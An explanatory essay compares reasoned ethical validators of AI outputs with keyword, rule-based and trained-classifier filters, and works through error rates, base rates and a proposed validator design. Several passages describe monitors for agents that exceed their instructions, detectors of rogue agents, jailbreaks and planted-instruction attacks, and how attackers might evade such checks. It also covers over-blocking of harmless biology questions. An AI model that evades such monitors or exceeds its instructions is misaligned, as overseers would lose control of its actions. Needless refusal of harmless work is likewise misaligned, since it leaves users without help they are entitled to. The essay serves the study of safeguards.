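# Reasoned ethical checks on AI outputs, compared with keyword and rule-based filters

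## What a runtime check is and how its errors are counted

A runtime check examines an AI model's output while the model is in use, before the output reaches a user or takes effect. The component that does this is called a checker, or a guardrail in much of the technical literature. Checkers range from lists of forbidden words to language models that weigh whether an output is ethically acceptable. They are now common in commercial systems. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found output filtering in production at all four providers it surveyed (Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). It is much less clear whether checkers that reason catch harms that simpler ones miss, and the answer depends heavily on how one counts a checker's mistakes.

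### Training a model and checking its outputs

*Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety* (Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, 2024) defines a foundation model as a large machine-learning model that developers pre-train on massive amounts of data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. In pre-training, which is self-supervised, the model learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts, without people labelling the right answers. The same model may draft contracts and answer medical questions, so nobody can review all its possible outputs in advance.

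Developers can shape a model's behaviour in training by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. For instance, they can give it examples of good answers or reward the answers that human raters prefer. In *Foundation Models as Guardrails*, Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues distinguish training from the use of a checker, which acts on each input or output without changing the parameters. An operator can therefore replace a faulty checker without retraining the model.

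Training alone is not enough because language models are probabilistic. As *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) explains, training can make a violation less likely but cannot guarantee that none will occur. The same limit applies to the many checkers that are themselves trained models, so the paper favours fixed symbolic rules where a business needs a guarantee. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety training as one layer of defence, alongside real-time checks, access controls and reviews of suspicious accounts.

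### One request from prompt to output

Suppose a property company gives its staff an assistant that runs on a foundation model. A manager asks it to write a letter to the tenant in flat 12, who owes two months' rent, and to email it today.

A checker can read the prompt before the model does any work. It can then reject the request, strip out personal data, or hold the request until someone supplies more information. Next, the model looks up the tenant's record, forms a plan and writes a draft, and a checker can inspect these intermediate results too. Shamsujjoha and colleagues reviewed 32 studies and matched interventions to the places where a checker can act. For intermediate results, they list only fairly mild responses: flag the result, evaluate it, or bring in a person.

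The next step is the tool call, the instruction that makes the email program send the letter. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes checks at this step on permissions, budgets and compliance with policy, along with dry runs and ways to roll an action back. Sending the letter can't be undone once the tenant has read it, so the check has to happen before the letter is sent. Finally, the assistant reports to the manager, and a checker can read that report too.

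*Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a defence for AI agents in commercial use, treats the output check as the last safeguard before a response reaches the user. This check can stop a bad response even when an attacker's instructions have already influenced the agent. It also examines the actual response, so it doesn't have to predict harm from the request as a prompt check does.

After reading the letter, the checker can pass it unchanged or block it, in which case the manager gets a refusal. It can also rewrite the letter, by deleting a sentence or sending the draft back to the model for another attempt. Or it can escalate the letter to a person for approval, which the survey considers a pragmatic control where the stakes are high, though it costs money and slows the system down. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a commercial variant in which a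 flagged biology request to the model Claude Fable 5 goes to a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer.

OpenAI combines several of these checks for GPT-6 Astra. In higher-risk uses, classifiers monitor the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass through it as it generates text. When the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the text or lets it resume. Every conversation also goes through two stages of checking. A fast classifier picks out messages about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower model, the "safety reasoner", examines them. Another monitor looks for agents that exceed their instructions, but it does not pause the agent while it checks. OpenAI concedes that harmful actions can occur before this monitor intervenes, which would be too late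 for an action that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

### Four kinds of checker

Checkers reach their verdicts in different ways. A keyword filter looks for listed words or text patterns, and would stop the letter if it contained a slur. A rule-based filter applies if-then conditions that people have written, such as "if a letter mentions eviction, send it to the legal department." A trained classifier has learned from labelled examples to score text for harm, but gives no reasons for the score.

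An ethical validator is a separate checker that weighs an output against an ethical standard (principles, values or a policy text), taking into account context and likely consequences. If the draft politely tells the tenant to leave by Friday or lose her belongings, a validator would have to consider whether the company has any right to do this and how the threat would affect her. A keyword filter could miss the threat, because the letter might not contain any listed words.

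A policy-reading model is similar to a validator. It is a language model that receives a written policy at runtime and checks whether content breaks it. OpenAI's safety reasoner, which sorts responses into a taxonomy of threats, works roughly this way. Operators often run several checkers together. *guardscope* (2026) gives the example of LlamaFirewall, which combines a detector for jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training), a check on whether an agent is keeping to its stated goal, and a scanner for insecure code.

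### Recall, false alarms and the base rate

Any checker can pass a harmful output or flag a harmless one. Recall is the share of harmful outputs that it catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. These measures can differ widely. Suppose 1,000 out of 1,000,000 outputs are harmful, and a checker has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It correctly flags 900 harmful outputs but wrongly flags 9,990 harmless ones, so its precision is about 8%.

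| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Passed | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%, even though both rates look respectable. Roughly eleven flags in twelve are false alarms. This happens because the base rate, the share of all outputs that are harmful, is so low that a small percentage of the harmless outputs outnumbers nearly all of the harmful ones. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each flag, the work takes 363 hours, including 333 on harmless text. Overall accuracy would hide this problem, because the checker gives the right verdict on about 99% of outputs. A checker that passed everything would be right on 99.9%.

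*StepShield* (2026), a study of detectors for AI agents that go rogue, does the same calculation with measured rates. In its test set, 8.1% of cases were rogue. A language-model judge caught 95.4% of them with a false-positive rate of 5.6%, so about 60% of its alerts were correct. A pattern-based guard caught 86% but also flagged 78% of the harmless cases, so only about 9% of its alerts were correct. The judge's 60% depends heavily on the 8.1% share of rogue cases, which seems high for ordinary traffic. If the judge had the same error rates on the million outputs above, where one in a thousand is harmful, fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct.

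F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which researchers often multiply by 100. It is low if either precision or recall is low. Because precision depends on the base rate, F1 does too. The invented checker scores about 15 on the million outputs. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless outputs, with the same recall and false-positive rate, it would wrongly flag only ten outputs and score 94. Test sets tend to contain a much larger share of harmful outputs than real traffic does, so a published F1 in the nineties is weak evidence about how many false alarms an operator will face.

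A checker's error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per step or per run. *DreamGuard* (2026), which presents a checker for AI agents, counts per run and treats a run as flagged if the checker intervenes at any step. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 39% of harmless fifty-step runs.

### Why the false-positive rate has to be fixed

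Many checkers return a score. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes such a check as one that releases an output if its risk score is at or below a threshold and withholds it otherwise. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. According to Ansari, Google lets customers choose among five threshold settings for each of four categories of harm.

Recall alone cannot rank two checkers, because a checker that flags everything reaches 100%. OpenAI reports that the two-stage monitor on its GPT-5.6 models has a recall of 94.8% on a set of deliberately hard biology cases and 80.6% on cybersecurity cases. OpenAI's table has no false-positive rate, so a reader cannot tell how much harmless work the monitor stopped to reach those figures.

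One remedy is to set every checker to the same false-positive rate, commonly 1%. Researchers adjust each checker's threshold until it flags one harmless output in a hundred, and then compare recall. A low rate suits practice because nearly all outputs are harmless, so this rate almost entirely determines how many people the checker obstructs. In the invented case, a 1% rate produces 9,990 false flags, while a 9% rate would produce 89,910.

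A false-positive rate of 9% is plausible. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, which flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases. The classifier returned only "safe" or "unsafe" in that test, so it had no threshold to adjust, and a fair comparison would require setting the other checkers to a 9% false-positive rate. The same classifier caught 54% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of malicious instructions planted in material that agents read, at a false-positive rate of 10%. Recall therefore depends on the type of harm as well as the checker.

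How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how much harm a miss would do and on what happens to people who are wrongly flagged. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to a weaker model. Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but that figure combines correct and false flags, so it gives neither recall nor a false-positive rate. In August Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on rules that exempted benign uses in more detail, and biology-related downgrades fell by about 85% in its tests. Downgraded users still got an answer from another capable model, so a checker that refused outright would presumably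 have to meet a stricter limit on false alarms.

All of these measures require someone to first label the outputs as harmful or harmless. This is fairly easy with slurs, but two conscientious reviewers might disagree about the letter to the tenant. A checker's recall would then depend on whose labels the tester used.

Nguyen and colleagues hold that language models can detect nuanced offences that keyword and statistical methods miss. An ethical validator, which reasons about ethics, ought to benefit from the same ability. To show that it does, it would have to catch harms the other methods miss at a tolerable rate of false alarms, measured as higher recall on the same outputs at the same false-positive rate. A raw count of extra catches would not be enough, because a validator that flags three times as many outputs as a keyword filter will probably catch more harm, and so would a keyword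 filter with a longer list.

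## Word lists, rules and trained classifiers

### Keyword filters

A longer list usually catches more, but how a keyword filter compares text with its list also matters. Many filters first normalise the text by making every letter lower-case, stripping stray punctuation and converting look-alike characters, so that a zero in place of an "o" no longer hides a word. They then reduce each word to its base form, so that one entry covers "threaten", "threatens" and "threatened". Finally, they compare the results with the list and, if they find a match, block the text or mask the word.

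Nvidia describes a filter of this kind in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), which presents models that generate video for training robots and self-driving cars. The filter screens the user's prompt, not the finished video. It reduces each word to its root with WordNetLemmatizer, which uses a lexical database of English, and compares the roots with a fixed list of objectionable words. A single match rejects the whole prompt. Nvidia describes no step for converting substituted characters back to letters, and without one a slur spelt with a zero in place of an "o" would pass. Prompts that pass the word list are then checked by a version of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, which Nvidia uses to catch requests whose harm lies in their meaning rather than in any single word.

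Cosmos compares whole words, which avoids the best-known failure of keyword filters. Cruder filters search for a forbidden string of letters anywhere in the text, so they also block harmless words that contain it. In 1996 AOL's sign-up system rejected residents of the English town of Scunthorpe because the second to fifth letters of its name spell an obscenity. According to the newsletter Tedium (2016), customer support told one resident that, for AOL's purposes, he lived in "Sconthorpe". Programmers still call such false matches the Scunthorpe problem.

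The problem continued after the 1990s. Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* cites a Guardian report from May 2020 that Twitter's pornography filter had kept Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, off its list of trending topics. Misspellings such as #cummnings and #sackcummimgs trended instead. The filter blocked a legitimate name but missed its misspellings, and someone who wanted to post a slur would also try misspelling it.

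Whole-word matching does not prevent false alarms when a blocked word also has an innocent sense. In 2006 a man in Manchester found that his council's filter had blocked his emails about a planning application because they contained the word "erection". Whole-word matching also cannot distinguish a letter that uses a slur from a complaint that quotes it. Operators can exempt known false alarms, but usually only after somebody has complained.

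*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of a word list on C4, a collection of web pages for training language models. The filter acted on training data rather than outputs, but the mechanism is the same. C4's makers had discarded every page that contained any word from a public list, which was compiled to keep bad words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, which was 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, so the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, so an output filter that blocks on a single match would likewise be more likely to block a forty-page report than a short reply.

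Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 pages the list had removed into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law or politics. Among the identity terms they tested, mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to get a page removed. In a sample of removed pages, they judged 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Using a model that infers dialect from wording, they estimated that the list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

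None of these figures is a false-positive rate, because nobody labelled the whole sample as harmful or harmless, and some of the pages outside the sexual clusters may have been hateful. The study does show that a word list can remove text very unevenly across groups. An output filter with the same pattern would refuse some groups of users far more often than others, and the difference would not be visible in a single average rate. Dodge and colleagues point out that a word's effect can depend on who says it, as with reclaimed slurs, and that innuendo can be hateful without containing any listed word. They advise against using blocklists at all when building web corpora.

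### Rules and their exceptions

A rule-based filter can combine several conditions. For example, the property company's rule, "if a letter mentions eviction, send it to the legal department", could include the exception "unless the letter only confirms that the company has dropped the case". Such rules can express ethical requirements as well as office procedure.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents nine such rules for a humanoid robot that guides patients with diabetes through exercise and meals in a rehabilitation centre. The rules use a format called SLEEC, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural, and the checker governs what the robot does as well as what it says. Under one rule, if a patient asks for food between meals, the robot by default explains why they can't eat yet. If the patient's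 glucose is low, the robot instead gives them an approved snack and informs the nurse. The default protects the patient's diet but somewhat limits their autonomy and dignity, and the exception applies when refusing food could be dangerous.

Longer rules chain their exceptions. Write C₀ for the condition that triggers the rule, C₁ and C₂ for the exceptions in order, and O₀, O₁ and O₂ for the corresponding actions. The software then works as follows:

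| Conditions that hold | Action |
|---|---|
| C₀ but not C₁ | O₀ |
| C₀ and C₁ but not C₂ | O₁ |
| C₀, C₁ and C₂ | O₂ |

A later exception applies only if all the earlier ones do. In the rule for training sessions, a patient who has stopped exercising gets the next exercise after a minute's rest, with three exceptions in this order: if the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot offers encouragement; if it has already offered encouragement, it asks on its screen how the patient wants to continue; and if the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts the nurse. Read strictly, the rule gives the next exercise to a patient who is in pain but has completed every repetition. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they leave severe problems to the robot's main program, but most people who read the rule in English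 would probably expect pain to override everything else.

To validate the rules, De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academics who had all published on SLEEC methods, and revised the rules as the interviews went on. The experts judged the rules generally correct, and their comments led to a new rule for patients who complain of tiredness. They disagreed about why the robot should withhold medical data when the patient hasn't consented. Two saw this as respect for the patient's autonomy, and one as a legal requirement. The robot would withhold the data in either case. People can agree on a rule without agreeing on its justification, which is a real advantage of rules. But the panel included no patients or nurses, and four specialists in the method are a narrow group to judge whether a robot treats patients well.

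The researchers then ran 750 simulated situations with randomly chosen conditions. In every one, the software selected the action that the rules prescribe. This shows that the software followed the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules are right, and De Sanctis and colleagues concede that their set may miss ethically relevant situations. The check added 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. Evaluating the rules took under 2 milliseconds of that, and communication and bookkeeping took most of the rest.

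In these tests, a program supplied whether each condition was true. On a ward, the robot would have to judge for itself whether a patient is "particularly distressed", one of the conditions in the meal rule, and that may well be harder than deciding how to respond.

### Rules over a model's internal features

For text, such conditions can come from the model that produces it. As a language model generates each token (a word or part of a word), patterns in its activations track what it is doing. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) define 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, building trust, discussing tax or telling someone to click on something, and write rules that combine them. Their rule against racist content fires only if the model is creating content, ethnic identity is a topic, and the model is threatening someone or spreading hate speech. A history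 lesson about an ethnic group meets the first two conditions at most, so it should pass, whereas a word list containing the group's name would block it.

To detect an element, Rozenfeld and colleagues collect a few hundred short texts that express it, instruct the model to think about the element while revising them, and record the model's activations. They then train a small neural network to recognise the elements from these recordings. GAVEL's rules therefore depend on a trained classifier, and when the classifier misreads an element, the rule is misapplied.

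In tests on conversations that GPT-4.1 had generated for nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, romance scams and encouragement of delusions, GAVEL's average false-positive rate was below 1%, even though the harmless conversations covered closely related subjects. On more general conversations, the rate was 0.8% for one public collection and 8.8% for another. Part of the gap may be due to conversation length, because an element usually counted as present if it had appeared anywhere in the conversation, which gave long chats more chances to satisfy a rule by accident. The rules also vary in how precisely they target the harm. The one against election propaganda fires whenever the model creates content about electoral politics, which would presumably include a neutral guide to voting.

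Rozenfeld and colleagues also gave GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, instructions on what to look for and had it judge the conversations. It did as well as GAVEL on plain violations. When the researchers diluted the harmful material with harmless chatter, GPT-4 caught only 12% of the conversations that encouraged delusions and 15% of those on election interference, while GAVEL caught more than 85% in every category. Newer models might do better, but a checker that can interpret a whole conversation does not necessarily outperform a simpler one that has access to different evidence.

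A signal from inside the model is of little use unless the server acts on it in time. Servers process many users' requests together, so the system has to match each signal to the right request and hold back the text until the check has run. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that does both for any detector an operator plugs in. In tests on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the share of HarmBench prompts that succeeded in eliciting harmful content fell from 39.4% to 3.3%. Wrongful refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that can sound dangerous, rose from 0.8% to 3.1%. The server kept at least 96% of its normal throughput. A trained classifier decided which responses counted as harmful, and the HarmBench figures depend on which classifier is used. With HarmBench's own classifier, the share fell from 50.1% to 8.4%.

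These headline results come from trained classifiers that score the activations for 15 targets, and the only rule is to refuse if any score crosses its threshold. Zhang and colleagues tested rules over named features separately. For Qwen3-4B, they used a transcoder, a tool that re-expresses activations as a very large set of features, many of which each respond to a single concept. Their rules used 15 of its 163,840 features. The cybercrime rule alone cut the success rate of cybercrime prompts from 46.5% to 1.0%, with wrongful refusals at 2.7%. A similar tool on another small model, Gemma-3-4B, gave weaker results. Its rule for chemical and biological harm only reduced the success rate from 46.3% to 25.9%, and its rules for cybercrime and misinformation each fired on 9% of the harmless prompts. Such rules probably work well only where the tool has isolated a feature that matches the concept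 in the policy.

### How trained classifiers draw a boundary

To build a trained classifier, people or another model first label a collection of texts as harmful or harmless. A program converts each text into a list of numbers x₁ to xₙ. In a logistic classifier, the simple type that Zhang and colleagues fitted, training then finds a weight for each number and a constant b, and the classifier scores a text as

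z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Training adjusts the weights until harmful examples tend to have positive scores (z) and harmless ones negative scores. The boundary between the two classes is where z = 0, and the further a text is from it, the more positive or negative its score. The formula 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts z into a number between 0 and 1, which people often read as the probability of harm. Larger neural networks can have more complicated boundaries, but they are also trained by adjusting weights.

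The people who label the examples may have read the written policy, but the classifier learns only from the labeled examples, and it will pick up any pattern that separates the harmful ones from the harmless ones. If most of the examples that mention an ethnic group are hateful, mentioning the group will count towards a harmful score. Rozenfeld and colleagues warn that a detector trained on hate speech may flag harmless discussion of ethnic cultures. Changing the policy also requires new labels and more training, as when Anthropic retrained its biology classifier to exempt more benign uses.

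The operator then sets a threshold, and the filter blocks any text that scores above it. Suppose a classifier gives 0.64 to the letter that threatens the tenant with the loss of her belongings, and 0.58 to a lawful notice about her arrears. A threshold of 0.5 blocks both letters, 0.6 blocks only the threat, and 0.7 blocks neither. The operator can change the threshold without retraining the classifier. But if the lawful notice had scored higher than the threat, no threshold could have blocked only the threat.

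The same method works on images. The output filter in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* examines generated video frame by frame. To train it, Nvidia had a vision-language model label frames from its video collection and generated extra videos to cover rare cases. People also labeled a portion as a standard of comparison. An existing image model converts each frame into numbers, and a small neural network uses them to assign the frame to a safe or an unsafe class. One frame classed as unsafe flags the whole video, so false alarms can accumulate across frames as they do across the steps of an agent's run.

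Studies of reasoning checkers need to compare them with trained classifiers. A reasoning checker may beat a keyword filter because it reads whole passages instead of single words, because it draws on what it learned in training, or because it reasons. A trained classifier shares the first two advantages, so only a comparison with one can begin to show what the reasoning contributes.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the result of a comparison, as the GAVEL experiments show. Rozenfeld and colleagues compared GAVEL with Google's Perspective, OpenAI's moderation tool, Llama Guard 4, and a classifier that they trained on activations from the nine kinds of misuse. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of harmless conversations that a checker passes. Readers can estimate recall from this figure.

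| Checker | Balanced accuracy | False-positive rate | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.55 | 2% | about 12% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.69 | under 1% | about 38% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.93 | 3% | about 89% |
| Activation classifier | 0.92 | 7% | about 91% |
| GAVEL | 0.96 | under 1% | about 92% |

GAVEL's recall is about 80 points higher than that of Perspective, which Google built to score abusive comments, not scams. But it is only about one point higher than the activation classifier's, and the rules mainly help by lowering the rate of false alarms. Readers who saw only the comparison with Perspective would credit the rules with a gain that an ordinary classifier also achieves. They could make the same mistake about a validator tested only against a word list.

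Unequal false-positive rates can mislead here too. Zhang and colleagues compared their framework with Llama Guard 3 as an output filter. Their framework released harmful content on 1.7% of HarmBench prompts, against 3.3% for Llama Guard, but it also had a higher rate of wrongful refusals, 3.1% against 1.1%. Part of its lead may reflect a stricter setting. Using the two together reduced harmful releases to 0.5%, with wrongful refusals at 3.3%.

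### The case for simple checkers

Simple checkers are fast. A keyword filter needs little more than one lookup per word. GAVEL, which does much more, added 0.21 milliseconds per token to a model that took 31.8 milliseconds to generate each token. A checker that generated text at the same speed as that model would take more than six seconds to write 200 tokens of reasoning before its verdict.

A keyword filter also returns the same result for the same text every time, as does a written rule whose conditions are settled. Trained classifiers are sometimes slightly less consistent. When Zhang and colleagues submitted each prompt twice, 0.8% to 6.3% of pairs received different decisions under their classifier-based policies. The arithmetic on a busy server varies slightly with the other requests in the batch, which can alter both the generated text and its score. In a slower mode that removes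 this effect, all 5,964 pairs matched.

A third advantage of word lists and rules is that people can audit them. An operator can look up which word made a keyword filter block a letter, or which clause of a written rule applied. Zhang and colleagues' framework records the rule, score and threshold behind each refusal, and an operator can replay a single test run to find out what any selection of rules would have released. In their tests, the transcoder's rule against reproducing the text of books added 7 percentage points of wrongful refusals, so a service that didn't need that rule could switch it off and keep the rest. A trained classifier is much harder to audit. Nobody can tell from its score which feature of the letter was responsible, and the tenant's landlord could hardly contest it.

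When a checker is predictable, people can work out what it responds to and how to avoid it. The misspelt hashtags are a harmless example. Rozenfeld and colleagues expect attackers to look for ways of causing harm without triggering the elements in GAVEL's rules, but they think this would be difficult, because a scam depends on elements such as the threat or the request for payment.

### Vehicles in the park

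A more basic objection is that no finite list can anticipate every case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known illustration in 1958, with a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is debatable whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart held that general words have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he gave two reasons why better drafting cannot remove the penumbra. Rule-makers cannot know all the combinations of facts that the future will bring, and because they haven't pictured those combinations, their own aims are partly unsettled. For example, until a child arrives with an electric toy car, nobody has had to decide how much of the park's quiet to give up for the child's pleasure.

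Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, answered Hart the same year with a case that challenges even the core. Some local people want to put a working Second World War military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out.

The company's rule about eviction has both weaknesses. It would miss the threat to the tenant if the threat didn't use the word "eviction", and it would hold up a letter assuring her that the company is not planning her eviction.

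Defenders of rules can reply that rules can include exceptions. The park rule can exempt ambulances and memorials, and the SLEEC format exists largely to allow such clauses. De Sanctis and colleagues can load a revised set of rules without changing the rest of the robot's software. Evaluation time grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but in their tests it mostly stayed below 300 milliseconds for sets of around 300 clauses, far more than their nine rules contain. Rozenfeld and colleagues also provide a tool that drafts new rules and training examples from a description of the violation. Hart himself did not think the penumbra made rules useless, since most cases fall within the core.

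For a robot with a few tasks in one building, this reply seems to me largely right.

The list of exceptions may be nearly complete, and a nurse can handle the rest. A general-purpose assistant has no such boundary. People also tend to add an exception only after they meet a case that needs it, which is too late for an email that has already been sent. Exceptions can interact badly, as they do for the patient in pain, and they introduce new words with their own penumbras. An exemption for emergencies, for example, requires a test of what counts as an emergency. Hart's point about unsettled aims is even harder to answer. Sometimes an exception is missing because the operator has never decided what it wants, and more drafting won't help until somebody makes the ethical judgement.

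Trained classifiers escape the objection in one respect, because they are not confined to listed cases. They score any new text by its resemblance to the labelled examples. But resemblance is a poor guide to a rule's purpose. The truck on the pedestal looks like any other truck, and a checker could allow it for the right reason only by considering why the park keeps vehicles out.

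## How a reasoned ethical validator works

Supporters of ethical validators hope that a checker can take a rule's purpose into account, which requires more than the text of the output. An ethical validator therefore has four inputs: the user's prompt, the output, the earlier conversation and an ethical standard. A keyword filter needs only the output and a list of keywords. In the case of the letter to the tenant, the prompt shows what the manager wanted, the conversation might show that the tenant has already agreed to a payment plan, and the standard sets out how the company should treat its tenants.

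The validator then has to find the parts of the standard that apply to the output, work out who the output would affect and how, and reach a decision even when principles conflict. It returns a verdict, its reasons and a measure of its confidence. The verdict may be a label, such as "block", or a risk score that other software compares with a threshold.

Risk and confidence are easy to confuse. A validator could be nearly certain that one letter to a tenant is slightly rude, and quite unsure whether another would frighten her out of her home. An operator would probably send the first letter and show the second to a person, but a single score might not distinguish the two cases. The validator's reasons also state the principle it applied, which gives people a basis for disputing the verdict. But those reasons are model output too, and may be wrong even when the verdict is right.

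A policy-reading model does much of what an ethical validator does, but it judges only whether the content breaks the written policy. If the policy doesn't mention tenants' belongings, the model should pass a letter that threatens to seize them. A validator with the principle "treat tenants fairly" could still flag it. The difference shrinks if the operator writes principles into the policy.

### Kurishita's Ethical Reasoning Validator

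Jon Kurishita, a retired cyber security engineer and freelance AI safety researcher, sets out one detailed design in *Welcome to Kurishita's AI Alignment Series*, self-published in 2025. The design places a "Dynamic Policy Layer", a kind of firewall, between a foundation model and its users, and the layer's Ethical Reasoning Validator judges the model's outputs. The validator is only a proposal. The chapters on its architecture, governance and implementation describe several kinds of planned test on a dummy foundation model but report no results, so the validator has no measured recall or false-positive rate.

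Kurishita, in *DPL*, contrasts the validator with safety mechanisms that rely solely on keywords or rules, and says it should do better because it considers nuances of language, context and potential consequences. The comparison omits trained classifiers, which also go beyond single words. As evidence, Kurishita cites Bai and colleagues (2022), who introduced Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to critique and revise its own answers against written principles. This evidence is indirect, because Kurishita elsewhere classes Constitutional AI as a training-time method. The method's success would suggest that models can apply principles to text, but it can't show that a separate checker at runtime catches more than a keyword filter.

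The validator itself would be a language model, much smaller than the one it checks and intended to finish each evaluation in under a second. It would contain "value modules", each responsible for one ethical dimension: fairness, honesty, safety, privacy, security or transparency. The privacy module, for instance, would look for disclosures of sensitive personal information. Kurishita would prefer to store the ethical standard, called the Ethical Baseline, as a knowledge graph, a network that links concepts, principles and rules. The validator could read this graph but not alter it.

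Kurishita, in *Setup and Implementation*, sets out the evaluation in eight steps:

1. The validator receives the output, and possibly the prompt and its context, in a structured format.
2. It preprocesses this material, for example by splitting the text into tokens.
3. Each relevant value module produces a score and a justification.
4. The validator retrieves the relevant parts of the baseline.
5. A reasoning engine applies them to the material and the modules' results, and produces a risk score for each ethical dimension.
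6. The validator writes a structured explanation.
7. It combines the modules' scores and justifications.
8. It returns the overall risk score, the modules' scores, the explanation and a confidence score.

The context can include the conversation history, a user profile, warnings from faster detection modules and, if the operator can access it, the foundation model's reasoning.

The modules score the output before the validator retrieves the baseline, so they can rely only on what they learned in training. The reasoning engine does apply the baseline, but step 7, read literally, combines only the modules' scores. The step with the most ethical reasoning would then not affect the overall score. Kurishita may well intend the engine's scores to count, but anyone who built the system would have to decide whether they do.

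It is also unclear how much reasoning the engine does. Kurishita suggests that it could compare the output with similar past cases, or use a machine-learning system that predicts risk scores. The latter could be little more than a trained classifier. The explanation, which Kurishita calls an "ethical chain-of-thought", comes after the scoring. Kurishita suggests, for example, filling in a template with the results. Such an explanation might report the scores accurately without having influenced them. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so the reasoning can at least affect the verdict.

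### From score to intervention

The validator's response depends on how serious the problem appears. In *Appendix*, Kurishita sorts behaviour into three zones. In the green zone, the system only keeps a log. In the grey zone, it can insert a correction into the model's context, such as a reminder to give unbiased information, or briefly examine the exchange in an isolated environment called a "preview" sandbox. Red-zone cases go to a more secure sandbox for lengthy simulations and possibly human review, and the system can suspend the conversation meanwhile. If a check takes a long time, the user sees a notice about additional safety checks and can wait or change the subject.

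Before choosing an intervention, the system tries to allow for false alarms. Kurishita, in *DPL: Technical Details*, gives an example formula:

adjusted risk = risk − k × likelihood of a false positive

The constant k sets the strength of the correction. If the risk is 0.60, the likelihood of a false positive is 0.40 and k is 0.5, the adjusted risk is 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, the output would now pass.

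The likelihood of a false positive rises when a detector has a long record of false alarms, which seems sensible, but it also rises when the validator has low confidence. The less sure the validator is that a letter threatens the tenant, the lower the adjusted risk and the less likely the system is to step in. When the possible harm is serious, doubt should make the system more likely to step in, since it is a reason for somebody to look at the letter. Kurishita proposes elsewhere that very uncertain evaluations should trigger a review, so a builder would need to make sure that the subtraction didn't cancel the review.

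### Averages, maximums and vetoes

The modules' scores have to become one overall score. As an example of how to do this, Kurishita gives a weighted average:

R = Σ(wᵢ × sᵢ) ÷ Σwᵢ

Here sᵢ is the score from module i, wᵢ is its weight, and R is the overall risk. Kurishita describes each module's score as a degree of *alignment* with its value, so a high score should be good, but then calls the average of these scores a risk. For the formula to make sense, either the modules must report risk or the software must convert their scores, for instance by subtracting each from 1.

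Suppose the assistant writes a courteous and accurate letter to the tenant in flat 12, and encourages her by mentioning that the tenant in flat 14, whom it names, arranged a payment plan after her cancer diagnosis. A validator with five modules examines the letter. Fairness, honesty, safety and transparency each report a risk of 0.05, and privacy reports 0.95. With equal weights,

R = (4 × 0.05 + 0.95) ÷ 5 = 0.23

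If the system blocks outputs at 0.5 or above, the letter passes. Doubling the weight of privacy gives

R = (4 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.95) ÷ 6 = 0.35

and it still passes. Privacy would need four times the weight of each other module, as much as all of them together, for the score to reach 0.5.

| Way of combining the scores | Overall risk | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 0.23 | Passes |
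| Average, privacy weighted double | 0.35 | Passes |
| Average, privacy weighted four times | 0.50 | Blocked |
| Maximum | 0.95 | Blocked |

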